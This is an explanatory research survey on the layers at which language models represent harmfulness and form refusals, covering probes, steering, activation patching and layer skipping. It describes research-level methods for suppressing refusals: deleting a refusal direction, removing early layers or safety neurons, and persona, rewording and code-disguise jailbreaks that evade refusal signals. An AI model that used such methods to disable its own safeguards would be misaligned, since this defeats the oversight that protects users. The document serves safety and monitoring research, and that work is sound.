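# Why safety-relevant features appear early in language models, and what that implies for monitoring and steering

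## What does it mean for a feature to appear at a layer?

Large language models process text through a fixed sequence of layers. Suppose someone asks a model with 32 layers how to build a bomb. The request passes through all 32 before the model produces the first word of its reply, which in most chat models begins a refusal. Researchers with access to the model can record its internal values after every layer, and they want to identify the layer at which the model represents the request as harmful.

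Developers must choose which layer to work on when they want to flag dangerous requests, push a model towards refusing, or train it to withstand manipulation. Several groups have found that harmful and harmless requests separate within the first few layers, while in other experiments the decision to refuse appears near the middle. Both results can hold for the same model. Harmfulness is a feature, meaning a property of the text, or of the answer the model is preparing, that the model's internal values represent. The phrase "the feature appears at layer 5" means different things in different experiments. Telling those meanings apart takes some knowledge of how a model computes and of the tools for looking inside it.

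### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

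Every layer updates these vectors in two moves. Its attention part brings information into a token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, and never from later ones. Its feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there. If h(l) stands for one token's vector at the start of layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + feed-forward

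The attention term depends on this token and all earlier ones, and the feed-forward term depends on h(l) plus the attention term. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

In the equation, each layer adds to h(l) instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. If a classifier can read harmfulness at layer 20, it may therefore be reading a signal that layer 4 wrote and the layers in between left unchanged. The layer where a signal first appears is more informative than the full list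 of layers where it is present.

### Which token to read

A twenty-token request produces twenty vectors at every layer, so identifying an activation (the values inside the model at one point in its run) requires both a layer and a token. Most studies read the last token's vector. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so only that vector can draw on the whole request, and the model also predicts the first word of its reply from it.

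In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is usually not part of the user's request, because chat software wraps the request in a template with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues call the markers after the request "post-instruction tokens" and take their measurements there (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024).

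Because these markers are the same for every prompt, the last marker's vector contains no information about a bomb before layer 1. Any such information found there later must have arrived through attention. The vector of the token "bomb" encodes the word from the start, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a token's identity is easy to recover in the earliest layers. A study that averages over all tokens, or reads at the dangerous word, can therefore find a feature at an earlier layer than a study that reads at the final marker, even in the same model.

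Positions only a few tokens apart can also carry different signals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the last token of the instruction carried mainly a harmfulness signal (information about whether the request is harmful), while the last token of the template carried mainly a refusal signal (information that pushes the model to decline). They looked at cases where the model had erred, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The harmful requests that the model had answered clustered with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but with other answered requests at the end of the template. The group adds in a LessWrong post that removing the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse harmful requests much less often.

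*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measures this separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The direction that marks harm at the instruction and the direction that marks refusal further on had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

### Tools that read activations

The most common tool is the linear probe, a small classifier. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, save the activation h at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that g(w·h + b) predicts the label, where g turns the sum into a probability or a yes-or-no answer. The model stays fixed. They score the probe by its accuracy or by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016)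 introduced the method for image networks and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's weaknesses, including that a probe may learn the task from its training examples instead of revealing what the model had already computed. A common check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does, as described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

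Difference-in-means finds a direction without fitting a classifier:

r(l) = average of h(l) over harmful requests − average of h(l) over harmless requests

A new request's score is then how far its activation lies along r(l). Arditi and colleagues computed such a vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, for every layer and every post-instruction token. They kept the vector that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else, so the layer they report for each model is the one where the vector best controlled refusal. The harmful and harmless instructions may well have been further apart at another layer.

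The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. It returns a ranked list of words for each layer, which makes it the easiest of these tools to understand. But Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information used in later layers may never appear as a top-ranked word.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then examine which texts activate a given direction, and may find one for weapons or apologies. The rebuilt activation is never exact, and the missing part can affect the model's output.

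### Tools that change activations

Reading a model's activations shows what information they contain, but to learn what the model does with that information, researchers have to intervene while it runs and observe the output.

The bluntest way to test what layers contribute is to remove one or more of them and see which abilities suffer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. A small loss after removal is therefore weak evidence that the layer played no part, since other layers may have made up for it.

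Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copy an activation from the second run into the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. If only one of the two prompts triggers a refusal, copying from the refusing run into the other tests whether an activation is sufficient to cause refusal, while copying the opposite way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two components each detect harm and either is enough to trigger a refusal, overwriting only one changes nothing, even though the model uses both.

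Steering adds a vector r to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αr, where α sets the strength. Researchers can also delete the part of h that lies along r. Arditi and colleagues did both in 13 open chat models. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and deleting the direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. They added the vector at a single layer but deleted the direction at every layer and every token, so only the addition is evidence of where the feature is located.

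### Four claims in one phrase

"Harmfulness appears at layer l" can make any of four claims, each of which calls for its own test.

In the weakest sense, harmfulness appears at layer l if a probe there can separate harmful from harmless requests that it has not seen, drawn from the same datasets as its training examples. This test is easy to pass. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports probe accuracies on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of 97.9% at the first layer, 99.6% in the middle and 99.5% at the last. Scores this high at every depth can hardly show at which layer the model recognises harm.

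A stronger claim is that harmfulness is readable at layer l on new data. To support it, the probe has to pass an out-of-distribution test, which uses requests from a different source than its training data. The same probes from Wang and colleagues flagged only 23.3%, 31.7% and 41.7% of the requests in AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests. A probe can fail like this if it has learned particular words (a lexical shortcut) or a dataset's style of phrasing (a format shortcut). Depth may matter more under this test. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported accurate probes at nearly every layer on familiar data. On unfamiliar requests, the probes missed more of the harmful ones near both ends of the network, and the five most accurate layers were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24. The probes were trained on only ten prompts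 for each type of harm and did much worse overall on a second model, so the exact layers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Neither result shows that the model does anything with the signal. Showing that requires intervening on the signal to test whether later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this for a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

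A model can also use information that a probe barely recovers, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in experiments on image models that count objects. Patching activations in the middle layers changed the models' answers, although probes recovered little of the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count, but patching no longer affected the answer. Image models are only an analogy for chat models, but these results are enough to show that a weak probe result does not rule out use.

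The last claim is that harmfulness already affects the next word at layer l, so the logit lens ranks refusal words above the opening of a helpful answer. This probably happens late, since Lad and colleagues propose that activations align with the vocabulary only from about the halfway point. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of multimodal models, found a consistent order: steering worked best at one layer, probes peaked at a later one, and the models settled on a word later still. The best layer for reading a feature can therefore differ from the best layer for changing it.

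This hypothetical example compares the four claims. A team studies a 32-layer chat model and always reads the last token of the template.

| Claim | Test | First layer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Readable on familiar data | A probe reaches 95% accuracy on held-out requests from its own datasets | 3 |
| Readable on new data | A probe reaches 90% accuracy on requests from other sources | 12 |
| Used by later layers | Copying in the activation from a matched harmless request turns a refusal into an answer | 16 |
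| Shapes the next word | The logit lens ranks "Sorry" above "Sure" | 23 |

By layer 3, attention has copied some information about the word "bomb" to the last token, and such words are enough to tell the classes apart in the probe's datasets. By layer 12, the activation also distinguishes harmful requests that contain no alarming word. Replacing it with a harmless activation at that layer doesn't remove the signal for good, because attention in layers 13 to 15 copies the signal from the request again. From layer 16 onward, the replacement does remove it. At layer 23, the vector aligns with the words of a refusal.

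Each number depends on the team's choices. If the team had required 99% accuracy in the first test, the answer might have been layer 6. Copying would have worked from layer 1 if the team had patched the tokens of the request itself, because swapping those vectors so early is almost the same as typing a different request.

### Early, middle and late

Here "early" means the first third of a model's layers, "middle" the second third and "late" the last. In a 32-layer model, counting from 1, layers 1 to 10 are early, 11 to 21 are middle and 22 to 32 are late. In the invented model, harmfulness is therefore readable in the early layers on familiar data. By the middle layers, it is also readable on new data and the model uses it. It is visible in the next word only in the late layers.

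Published work follows no common rule for which layers count as early. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, uses "early" for a layer 36% of the way through the network (layer 14 in the models it steers), which is in the middle third. A layer number should therefore always come with the model's total number of layers. Some researchers also count from 0, or record the vector before a layer rather than after it, which can shift a reported number by one.

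## What is the evidence that harm is detected in the early layers?

Two kinds of experiment support the claim that language models detect harm early. Some researchers train probes at every layer and find that the probes can tell harmful requests from harmless ones within the first few layers. Others skip layers while the model runs and find that its refusals depend most on layers near the start. But studies that compare the angles between activations find no separation between harmful and harmless requests in the lowest layers, even in some of the same models.

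### Probes at every layer

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, probed five families of open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon) with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from three public collections and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write harmless ones. At every layer, they recorded the last token's activation and trained two simple classifiers on it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary, and a small neural network (MLP) with one hidden layer of 100 units, which can learn a curved boundary.

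Both classifiers did about as well as guessing on the embedding, the token's vector before any layer has changed it. After one layer, accuracy in telling harmful from normal requests was nearly 80%, and within a few more layers it passed 95%.

A harder version of the test added a third class, jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusal training. With three classes, guessing would be right about a third of the time. Zhou and colleagues number layers from 0, so their layer 5 is the sixth layer.

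| Model | Classifier | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat (32 layers) | SVM | 0.313 | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
| | MLP | 0.329 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 (32 layers) | SVM | 0.313 | 0.391 | 0.624 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| | MLP | 0.329 | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (80 layers) | SVM | 0.313 | 0.722 | 0.767 | 0.902 | 0.971 |
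| | MLP | 0.329 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.987 |

All of these layers are well inside the first third. The SVM needed more layers than the MLP, especially in Mistral, where it was barely above chance after layer 0. Perhaps the information was there but no flat boundary could separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. The SVM's default settings could also be the cause, because they penalise large weights, which makes it less accurate when activations are small, as they may be in the first layers.

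Zhou and colleagues treat the chance-level score on the embedding as evidence that their classifiers were not overfitting, or just memorising their training examples. This is weak evidence because, in the chat format, the last token's vector is identical for every prompt before layer 0, so any classifier must give every prompt the same answer. The SVM scored exactly 0.313 on all ten models tested, as a fixed answer would.

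Testing on held-out prompts guards against memorising, but a classifier can still easily score well by detecting a difference between the collections that has nothing to do with harm, as another experiment in the paper shows. Zhou and colleagues trained the same classifiers to tell harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude. Accuracy averaged about 95% across layers, even though the topics were very similar and people find the two sets hard to tell apart. GPT-4's prompts were a little shorter, averaging 9.8 tokens against 13.9, but the group could not establish whether length was the reason.

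That result weakens the main finding considerably. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different writers, so a classifier could have scored 95% without using harmfulness. The three-way test has the same problem, since jailbreaks are often easy to recognise by their odd strings of characters or long fictional set-ups. These probes support only the weakest of the four claims set out earlier, that harmfulness is readable on familiar data.

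Base models, which have been pretrained on huge amounts of text but not trained to refuse, told harmful requests from normal ones about as well as aligned chat models did. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. This is plausible, because the pretraining text contains plenty about crime and how people judge it. But models also learn vocabulary and style during pretraining, and the base models could have separated the two sets of requests with those alone.

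### What happens after the first layers

The same group used the logit lens to decode each layer's activations into words. In the first few layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, the words were meaningless. Around layers 16 to 24 of 32, harmless requests produced words such as "glad" and "great", while harmful ones produced words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". In the last layers, the words became the opening words of an answer or a refusal. The Llama-2 base model's top words at these depths were not emotional but neutral, such as "answer", for both harmful and harmless requests.

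Zhou and colleagues propose that a model handles a request in three steps. The early layers separate harmful from harmless requests, the middle layers attach a negative or positive emotion, and the late layers turn that emotion into a reply. In their account, the model learns the first step during pretraining, and alignment connects it to the other two.

The word "emotion" overstates what the paper measured. Its list of negative words includes "cannot" and "refuse", its list of positive words includes "Sure" and "steps", and it explains that the labels refer only to whether the reply accepts or declines. The middle layers may simply hold an early version of the reply. Layers 16 to 24 also extend past the middle third of a 32-layer model into the final third.

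To measure how uniform these drafts were, the group took the top five words for each harmful prompt at a given layer, found the five that occurred most often across all prompts, and averaged the share of prompts in which each one appeared. In Llama-2-7b-chat, this share rose from 0.52 at layer 16 to 0.77 at layer 23. In Vicuna-7B, which answered more of the harmful requests, it fell from 0.27 to 0.12. Across seven models, those with a higher share tended to give fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was only −0.52, which is weak evidence with so few models.

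Even if the early signal does reflect harm, then, more than ten layers pass before anything resembling a refusal becomes visible in the words.

### Skipping layers

Layer removal tests whether refusals depend on the early layers. Zhao, Li and Sun (2023), in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*, ran the 40-layer Llama-2-13B-chat with one layer skipped at a time, passing the previous layer's output straight on. They then measured how much the model's output changed:

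effect of layer l = average of |N(x) − M(x)|

Here N(x) is the intact model's output score for prompt x, and M(x) is the score with layer l skipped. To see whether any layer stood out, they calculated the kurtosis of these effects:

kurtosis = average over layers of ((effect − mean effect) / standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis is large when one layer's effect is far from all the others, because it raises each layer's difference from the mean to the fourth power. It averaged 35.63 over 25 harmful prompts and 6.58 over 25 benign ones. The researchers tested 39 layers, leaving out the first, and 39 values can have a kurtosis of at most about 37.0, which happens when 38 are identical and one differs. So on harmful prompts, almost the entire effect came from one layer, layer 3, which is the model's fourth because these researchers also count from 0.

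Zhao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. They think layer 3 learned during safety training to recognise the kinds of harmful prompt in the training data, without any deeper understanding of harm.

The paper's own examples fit poorly with the idea that layer 3 detects harm. If it did, removing it should make the model treat a harmful request as harmless. The model without layer 3 still refused, although the score of its first word fell from above 0.99 to 0.374. When asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, it replied that it could not provide harmful, unethical or illegal answers. This wording closely resembles the standard Llama-2 system prompt, the hidden instructions that came before every question. Without layer 3, the model seems to have failed to process the question and based its reply on those instructions instead.

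The high kurtosis may also be partly due to the model's confidence. The first word of its refusal of the harmful example had a score of about 0.99, and the score stayed there when the researchers skipped layer 1, 20 or 39. With the same layers skipped, the score for the planet question ranged from 0.30 to 0.89. When a model is almost certain of its first word, small disturbances have no visible effect and only a severe one shows up. A layer that is essential for every kind of text would then stand out on harmful prompts, even if it had no special role in safety.

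Results from two other models make this explanation more likely. In Llama-2-7B (32 layers) and Vicuna-13B (40 layers), skipping layer 1, the second layer, had the largest effect. Both models then produced only a repeated digit, whether the request was harmful or not. Skipping layer 4 made Vicuna answer the question about the planet correctly, but in Japanese. Zhao and colleagues suggest that layer 1 both extracts basic features from the text and judges whether it is harmful. This experiment can support only the claim about basic features, because skipping layer 1 ruined the output for harmless requests too.

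### A stricter removal test

Two years later, the same three researchers returned to the question in *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey with new experiments. They removed runs of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B and two other models, using 500 harmful requests. This time GPT-4o judged whether the model's reply had become harmful, so a string of digits no longer counted as a change.

Each layer's score was the share of requests for which removing a run of consecutive layers that included it turned a refusal into a harmful reply. In Llama-2-7B, the score peaked at about 0.76 at layer 2, fell steeply until layer 5, and was close to zero after layer 13. The researchers place the effect in layers 2 to 12 of the model's 32.

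This is better evidence than the 2023 result, but the scoring is imprecise. The researchers removed runs of consecutive layers from every starting point, and if removing a run changed the answer, every layer in it got equal credit. If removing layers 2 to 5 changes the answer only because layer 2 is missing, layers 3, 4 and 5 still get credit. So the range of 2 to 12 is probably wider than the set of layers that matter. The peak at layer 2 is less likely to be an artifact of the scoring, since a layer near the edge of the network belongs to fewer runs than one in the middle and has fewer chances to get credit.

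Damage to general language processing remains a possible explanation, because every later layer depends on layer 2's output. A model could process a request too poorly to detect the harm in it and still write fluent text. To rule this out, an experiment would also have to measure which other abilities the model loses.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off small sets of parameters inside the layers instead of whole layers. When they worked upwards from the first layer, refusals had almost completely broken down by layer 10 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, and by layer 16 in Llama-3-8B. All three models have 32 layers. When they worked downwards from the last layer, refusals held until nearly all the sets were off.

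The models otherwise kept most of their abilities. Switching off all the sets lowered the average score on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test from 36.5 to 34.8 in Llama-2 and from 70.6 to 67.6 in Llama-3. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen parameters had little effect on refusals.

Of the removal experiments, this one gives the best evidence that early layers contribute something specific to refusing. However, the breakdown occurred when the group switched off the sets in the first 10 or 16 layers together, so the experiment does not show which layer mattered most. In Llama-3, the range extends halfway through the model. The group also judged harmfulness by looking for keywords in the replies, which is a cruder method than having another model read them.

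### A flatter profile

A second experiment in the 2025 study by Zhao, Li and Sun gives much less clear evidence for the early layers. The researchers left every layer of Llama-2-7B in place and shifted the activations of harmful requests towards the average for harmless ones, seven layers at a time. In the same groups of layers, they also switched off neurons (single values in the activations) that they had linked to safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests whose answers changed.

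| Layers changed (of 32) | Shifting activations | Switching off neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 66.8% | 10.8% |
| 12 to 18 | 58.4% | 8.0% |
| 22 to 28 | 54.8% | 0.4% |
| All layers | 92.8% | 46.8% |

A shift in layers 22 to 28 changed more than half of the answers, but it should have had very little effect if the model had finished detecting harm by layer 12. A shift in layers 2 to 12 changed only 12 percentage points more, and that gap probably overstates the importance of the early layers. Shifts carry only forward through the residual stream, so one at layer 2 also affects the middle and late layers.

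Switching off neurons changed clearly fewer answers in the late layers than in the early and middle layers, which were nearly equal. The changes from the three groups add up to 19.2% of answers, while switching off neurons in all layers at once changed 46.8%. Neurons in different parts of the network apparently compensate for one another, and some of them lie in layers outside the three groups.

Layer removal and activation shifts also measure different things. Skipping layer 2 removes everything that layer computes, including whatever later layers need to understand the request at all. Shifting an activation along one direction does not change the rest of it, so it is a cleaner test of where the harm-related part matters. That test shows an effect through most of the network.

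### Why some studies see no early separation

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) contradicts the early account more directly. It finds that a few neighbouring layers in the middle of the model are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The researchers call these "safety layers" and propose freezing them during later training to preserve the model's refusals. To find them, they first compared the vectors for different kinds of request at each layer. They then narrowed down the location by scaling the parameters of different layers and measuring how this changed the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Because the second step measures refusals, it may locate where the model uses the harm signal rather than where the signal first appears.

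In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the first kind of comparison in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 500 pairs of harmless requests and 500 pairs with one harmless and one harmful request, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two last-token vectors in each pair at each layer. In the earliest layers, the similarity was almost the same for both kinds of pair. A gap appeared several layers later, grew steeply and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content.

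Zhou and colleagues also studied two of these models. Their MLP reached 0.987 after the first layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 0.973 in Mistral-7B v0.2. Zhang and colleagues trained probes as well, and report high accuracy at some layers and low accuracy at others. They suggest disregarding probe results outside the safety layers.

The two findings are compatible, because probes and cosine similarity respond to different properties of the activations. Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates. In an early layer, harmless requests average (100, 2.5) and harmful ones average (100, −2.5). The cosine similarity of these two averages is

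(100 × 100 − 2.5 × 2.5) / (100² + 2.5²) = 9993.75 / 10006.25 ≈ 0.9988

which corresponds to an angle of less than three degrees. Now let each coordinate vary randomly from request to request with a standard deviation of 1. Two harmless requests then have a similarity of about 0.9999 on average. On a graph that runs from 0 to 1, nobody could tell the two curves apart.

A linear probe can classify inputs using only the sign of the second coordinate. Each class average lies 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so the probe is right about 99% of the time. Suppose that in a later layer the class averages on the second coordinate have grown to 40 and −40, with the same random variation.

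| Layer | Harmless average | Harmful average | Cosine similarity | Angle | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (100, 2.5) | (100, −2.5) | 0.9988 | 2.9° | 99.4% |
| Later | (100, 40) | (100, −40) | 0.724 | 43.6° | Almost 100% |

The difference between the classes is now 16 times larger. The cosine similarity has dropped sharply, but the probe had almost no room to improve. Probes are therefore useful for finding when a difference first becomes detectable, but they stop being informative after that. Cosine similarity shows when the difference becomes large compared with what the requests have in common.

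Early layers of a chat model probably resemble the first row, because the first few layers have added little to the starting vector that all prompts share (the 100 in the example). Subtracting the average over all requests would remove this shared part and leave (0, 2.5) and (0, −2.5), whose cosine similarity is −1. Comparing angles without this step can easily miss a difference that a probe finds.

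Zhou and colleagues' activations show the same delay when plotted with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Like cosine similarity, t-SNE depends on how large a difference is relative to the others. In most models, the harmful and harmless requests separated clearly only after 8 or 9 layers, long after the classifiers had passed 95%. The groups never separated well in base models, although probes did about as well there as in chat models. Alignment therefore seems to enlarge a difference that the base model already has.

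A small difference can affect what the model does, because a later layer can isolate the second coordinate as a probe does. But the arithmetic would be the same if that coordinate recorded who wrote the prompt rather than whether the prompt was harmful.

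## In which layers is the decision to refuse formed?

A model can answer a request that it represents as harmful, and refuse one that it represents as harmless, so even a genuine early harmfulness signal doesn't show where the model decides to refuse. Most experiments locate that decision in the middle layers, after harmfulness first becomes readable, but the exact layer varies widely between models and methods.

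### The search for a refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues selected a vector for controlling refusal in each of 13 chat models, and these vectors came from very different depths. The vector came from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, 26% of the way through the network, and from layer 62 of 80 (78%) in Qwen 72B. The median depth across the 13 models was about 56%. Depth followed no clear pattern even within the Llama-2 family, where the vector came from layer 14 of 32 (44%) in the 7B model and layer 26 of 40 (65%) in the 13B model.

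The search left out the last fifth of the layers because a direction that close to the output could work only by making words such as "sorry" more or less likely. The layer selected for Qwen 72B is just before the cut-off, so a wider search might have selected a later one.

The search finds the layer where adding a vector works best, which can be several layers before the model forms its own refusal signal. If a model normally forms that signal at layer 18, for example, a vector added at layer 14 can still cause a refusal, because layers 15 to 18 process it along with everything else in the residual stream.

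The method also could not distinguish refusal from harmfulness, because chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A difference between the two averages could represent either property, or both.

### Two signals at two tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) avoids this problem by using the model's mistakes. As described earlier, those mistakes revealed a harmfulness signal at the last token of the instruction and a refusal signal at the last token of the template. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens and found that activations clustered by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction.

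They then computed one direction at each position. In Llama-2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either one made Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so steering alone could not show that the directions had different meanings.

To separate them, the group designed a "reply inversion" test, in which the model has to say yes to a harmful request and no to a harmless one. The prompt states what a user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The group's slides give these examples:

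| What the user wants | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm both ways. The refusal direction had no visible effect on the cake question, where the answer was already "No". On the bomb question, it switched the answer to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. The refusal direction apparently pushes the model towards negative words, whatever the question.

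A commenter on the group's LessWrong post objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that the model learned to use when refusing. They expected that the model would give a mixture of refusals and answers similar to "No" if it weren't told to choose between two words. The test is therefore good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

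For jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. Retraining models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. Harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did.

The researchers used these findings to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation falls closer to the harmful or the harmless group, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. Among harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, Latent Guard identified 75% as harmful and Llama Guard 17.8%. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two were closer on other kinds of attack. The result still shows that a model can hold usable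 information about harm even when it fails to refuse.

These experiments separate the harmfulness and refusal signals by token, and a signal at a later token does not necessarily form in a later layer. But attention in any layer uses only the outputs of earlier layers. So if the template tokens get their information about harm from the end of the instruction, the harmfulness signal must exist there at least one layer before it can contribute to the refusal signal.

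### Where the two directions separate

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared the two directions at every layer of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the directions was highest around layer 12 and lowest in layers 20 to 28.

Perhaps attention copies the harmfulness signal to the template tokens by about layer 12, and later layers turn it into a plan for the reply. The comparison of angles fits this account but does not test it. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from UltraChat, so part of what the two directions share at layer 12 could be a difference in style between the two datasets.

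The peak at layer 12 also matters for the older result, because Arditi and colleagues took their direction from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model with the same number of layers. If the two signals overlap as much at that layer in Llama-3-8B, the direction probably represents harmfulness as well as refusal.

Chua and colleagues next examined three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27. Prompts that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but kept the harmfulness signal. Rewording the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The model answered the reworded prompts even though the refusal signal was active, so a high score along the refusal direction is evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

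The group also averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. For the persona and reworded prompts, both signals were now strong, as they were for ordinary harmful answers. For the code prompts, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those for harmless answers. So a model may detect harm only after it has begun writing the harmful text, which is usually too late for the signal to change the answer.

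HARC itself is a training method meant to close this gap, so that recognising harm reliably leads to refusal. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the training loss is

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The target m is the similarity that both should reach on harmful prompts. If m were 0.5, a jailbreak with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, all of it because p_ref is below the target. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity to either direction.

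The method applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to address attacks that hide the harm until the answer begins. Of two more terms, one keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model, and the other trains it directly on the text of refusals.

To choose layers, Chua and colleagues scored each one as

score = (1 − |a|) × (1 − |b|) × |c| × |d|

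where a is the cosine similarity between harmfulness and refusal in the prompt, and b is the same in the answer. The other two terms compare the prompt with the answer, c for harmfulness and d for refusal. A layer scores well if it keeps the two concepts apart and represents each one consistently. For example, a layer with a = b = 0.1 and c = d = 0.8 scores 0.52. Raising a and b to 0.8 brings the score down to 0.03.

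This procedure selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search excluded the final few layers of each model, and both ranges end at the last layer it allowed, so the separation may be as clean or cleaner in the excluded layers.

After training, the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Because the training included explicit refusals, it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from coupling the two signals. Alignment between the directions rose in the trained layers and stayed high in later layers, with little change in earlier ones.

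### Changing one layer after harm is readable

Skipping layers is a more direct test of which layers can still change the decision. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied FlexiDepth, a version of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computation by letting individual tokens skip some of layers 17 to 32. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers to 8.33% and FlexiDepth to 41.67%.

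The rate dropped to 9.6% when the researchers ran all the skipped layers while the model read the prompt, but only to 36.4% when they ran them just while it wrote the answer. Much of what determines a refusal therefore seems to happen before the model writes the first word of its reply.

Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or 20 reduced the rate of harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference.

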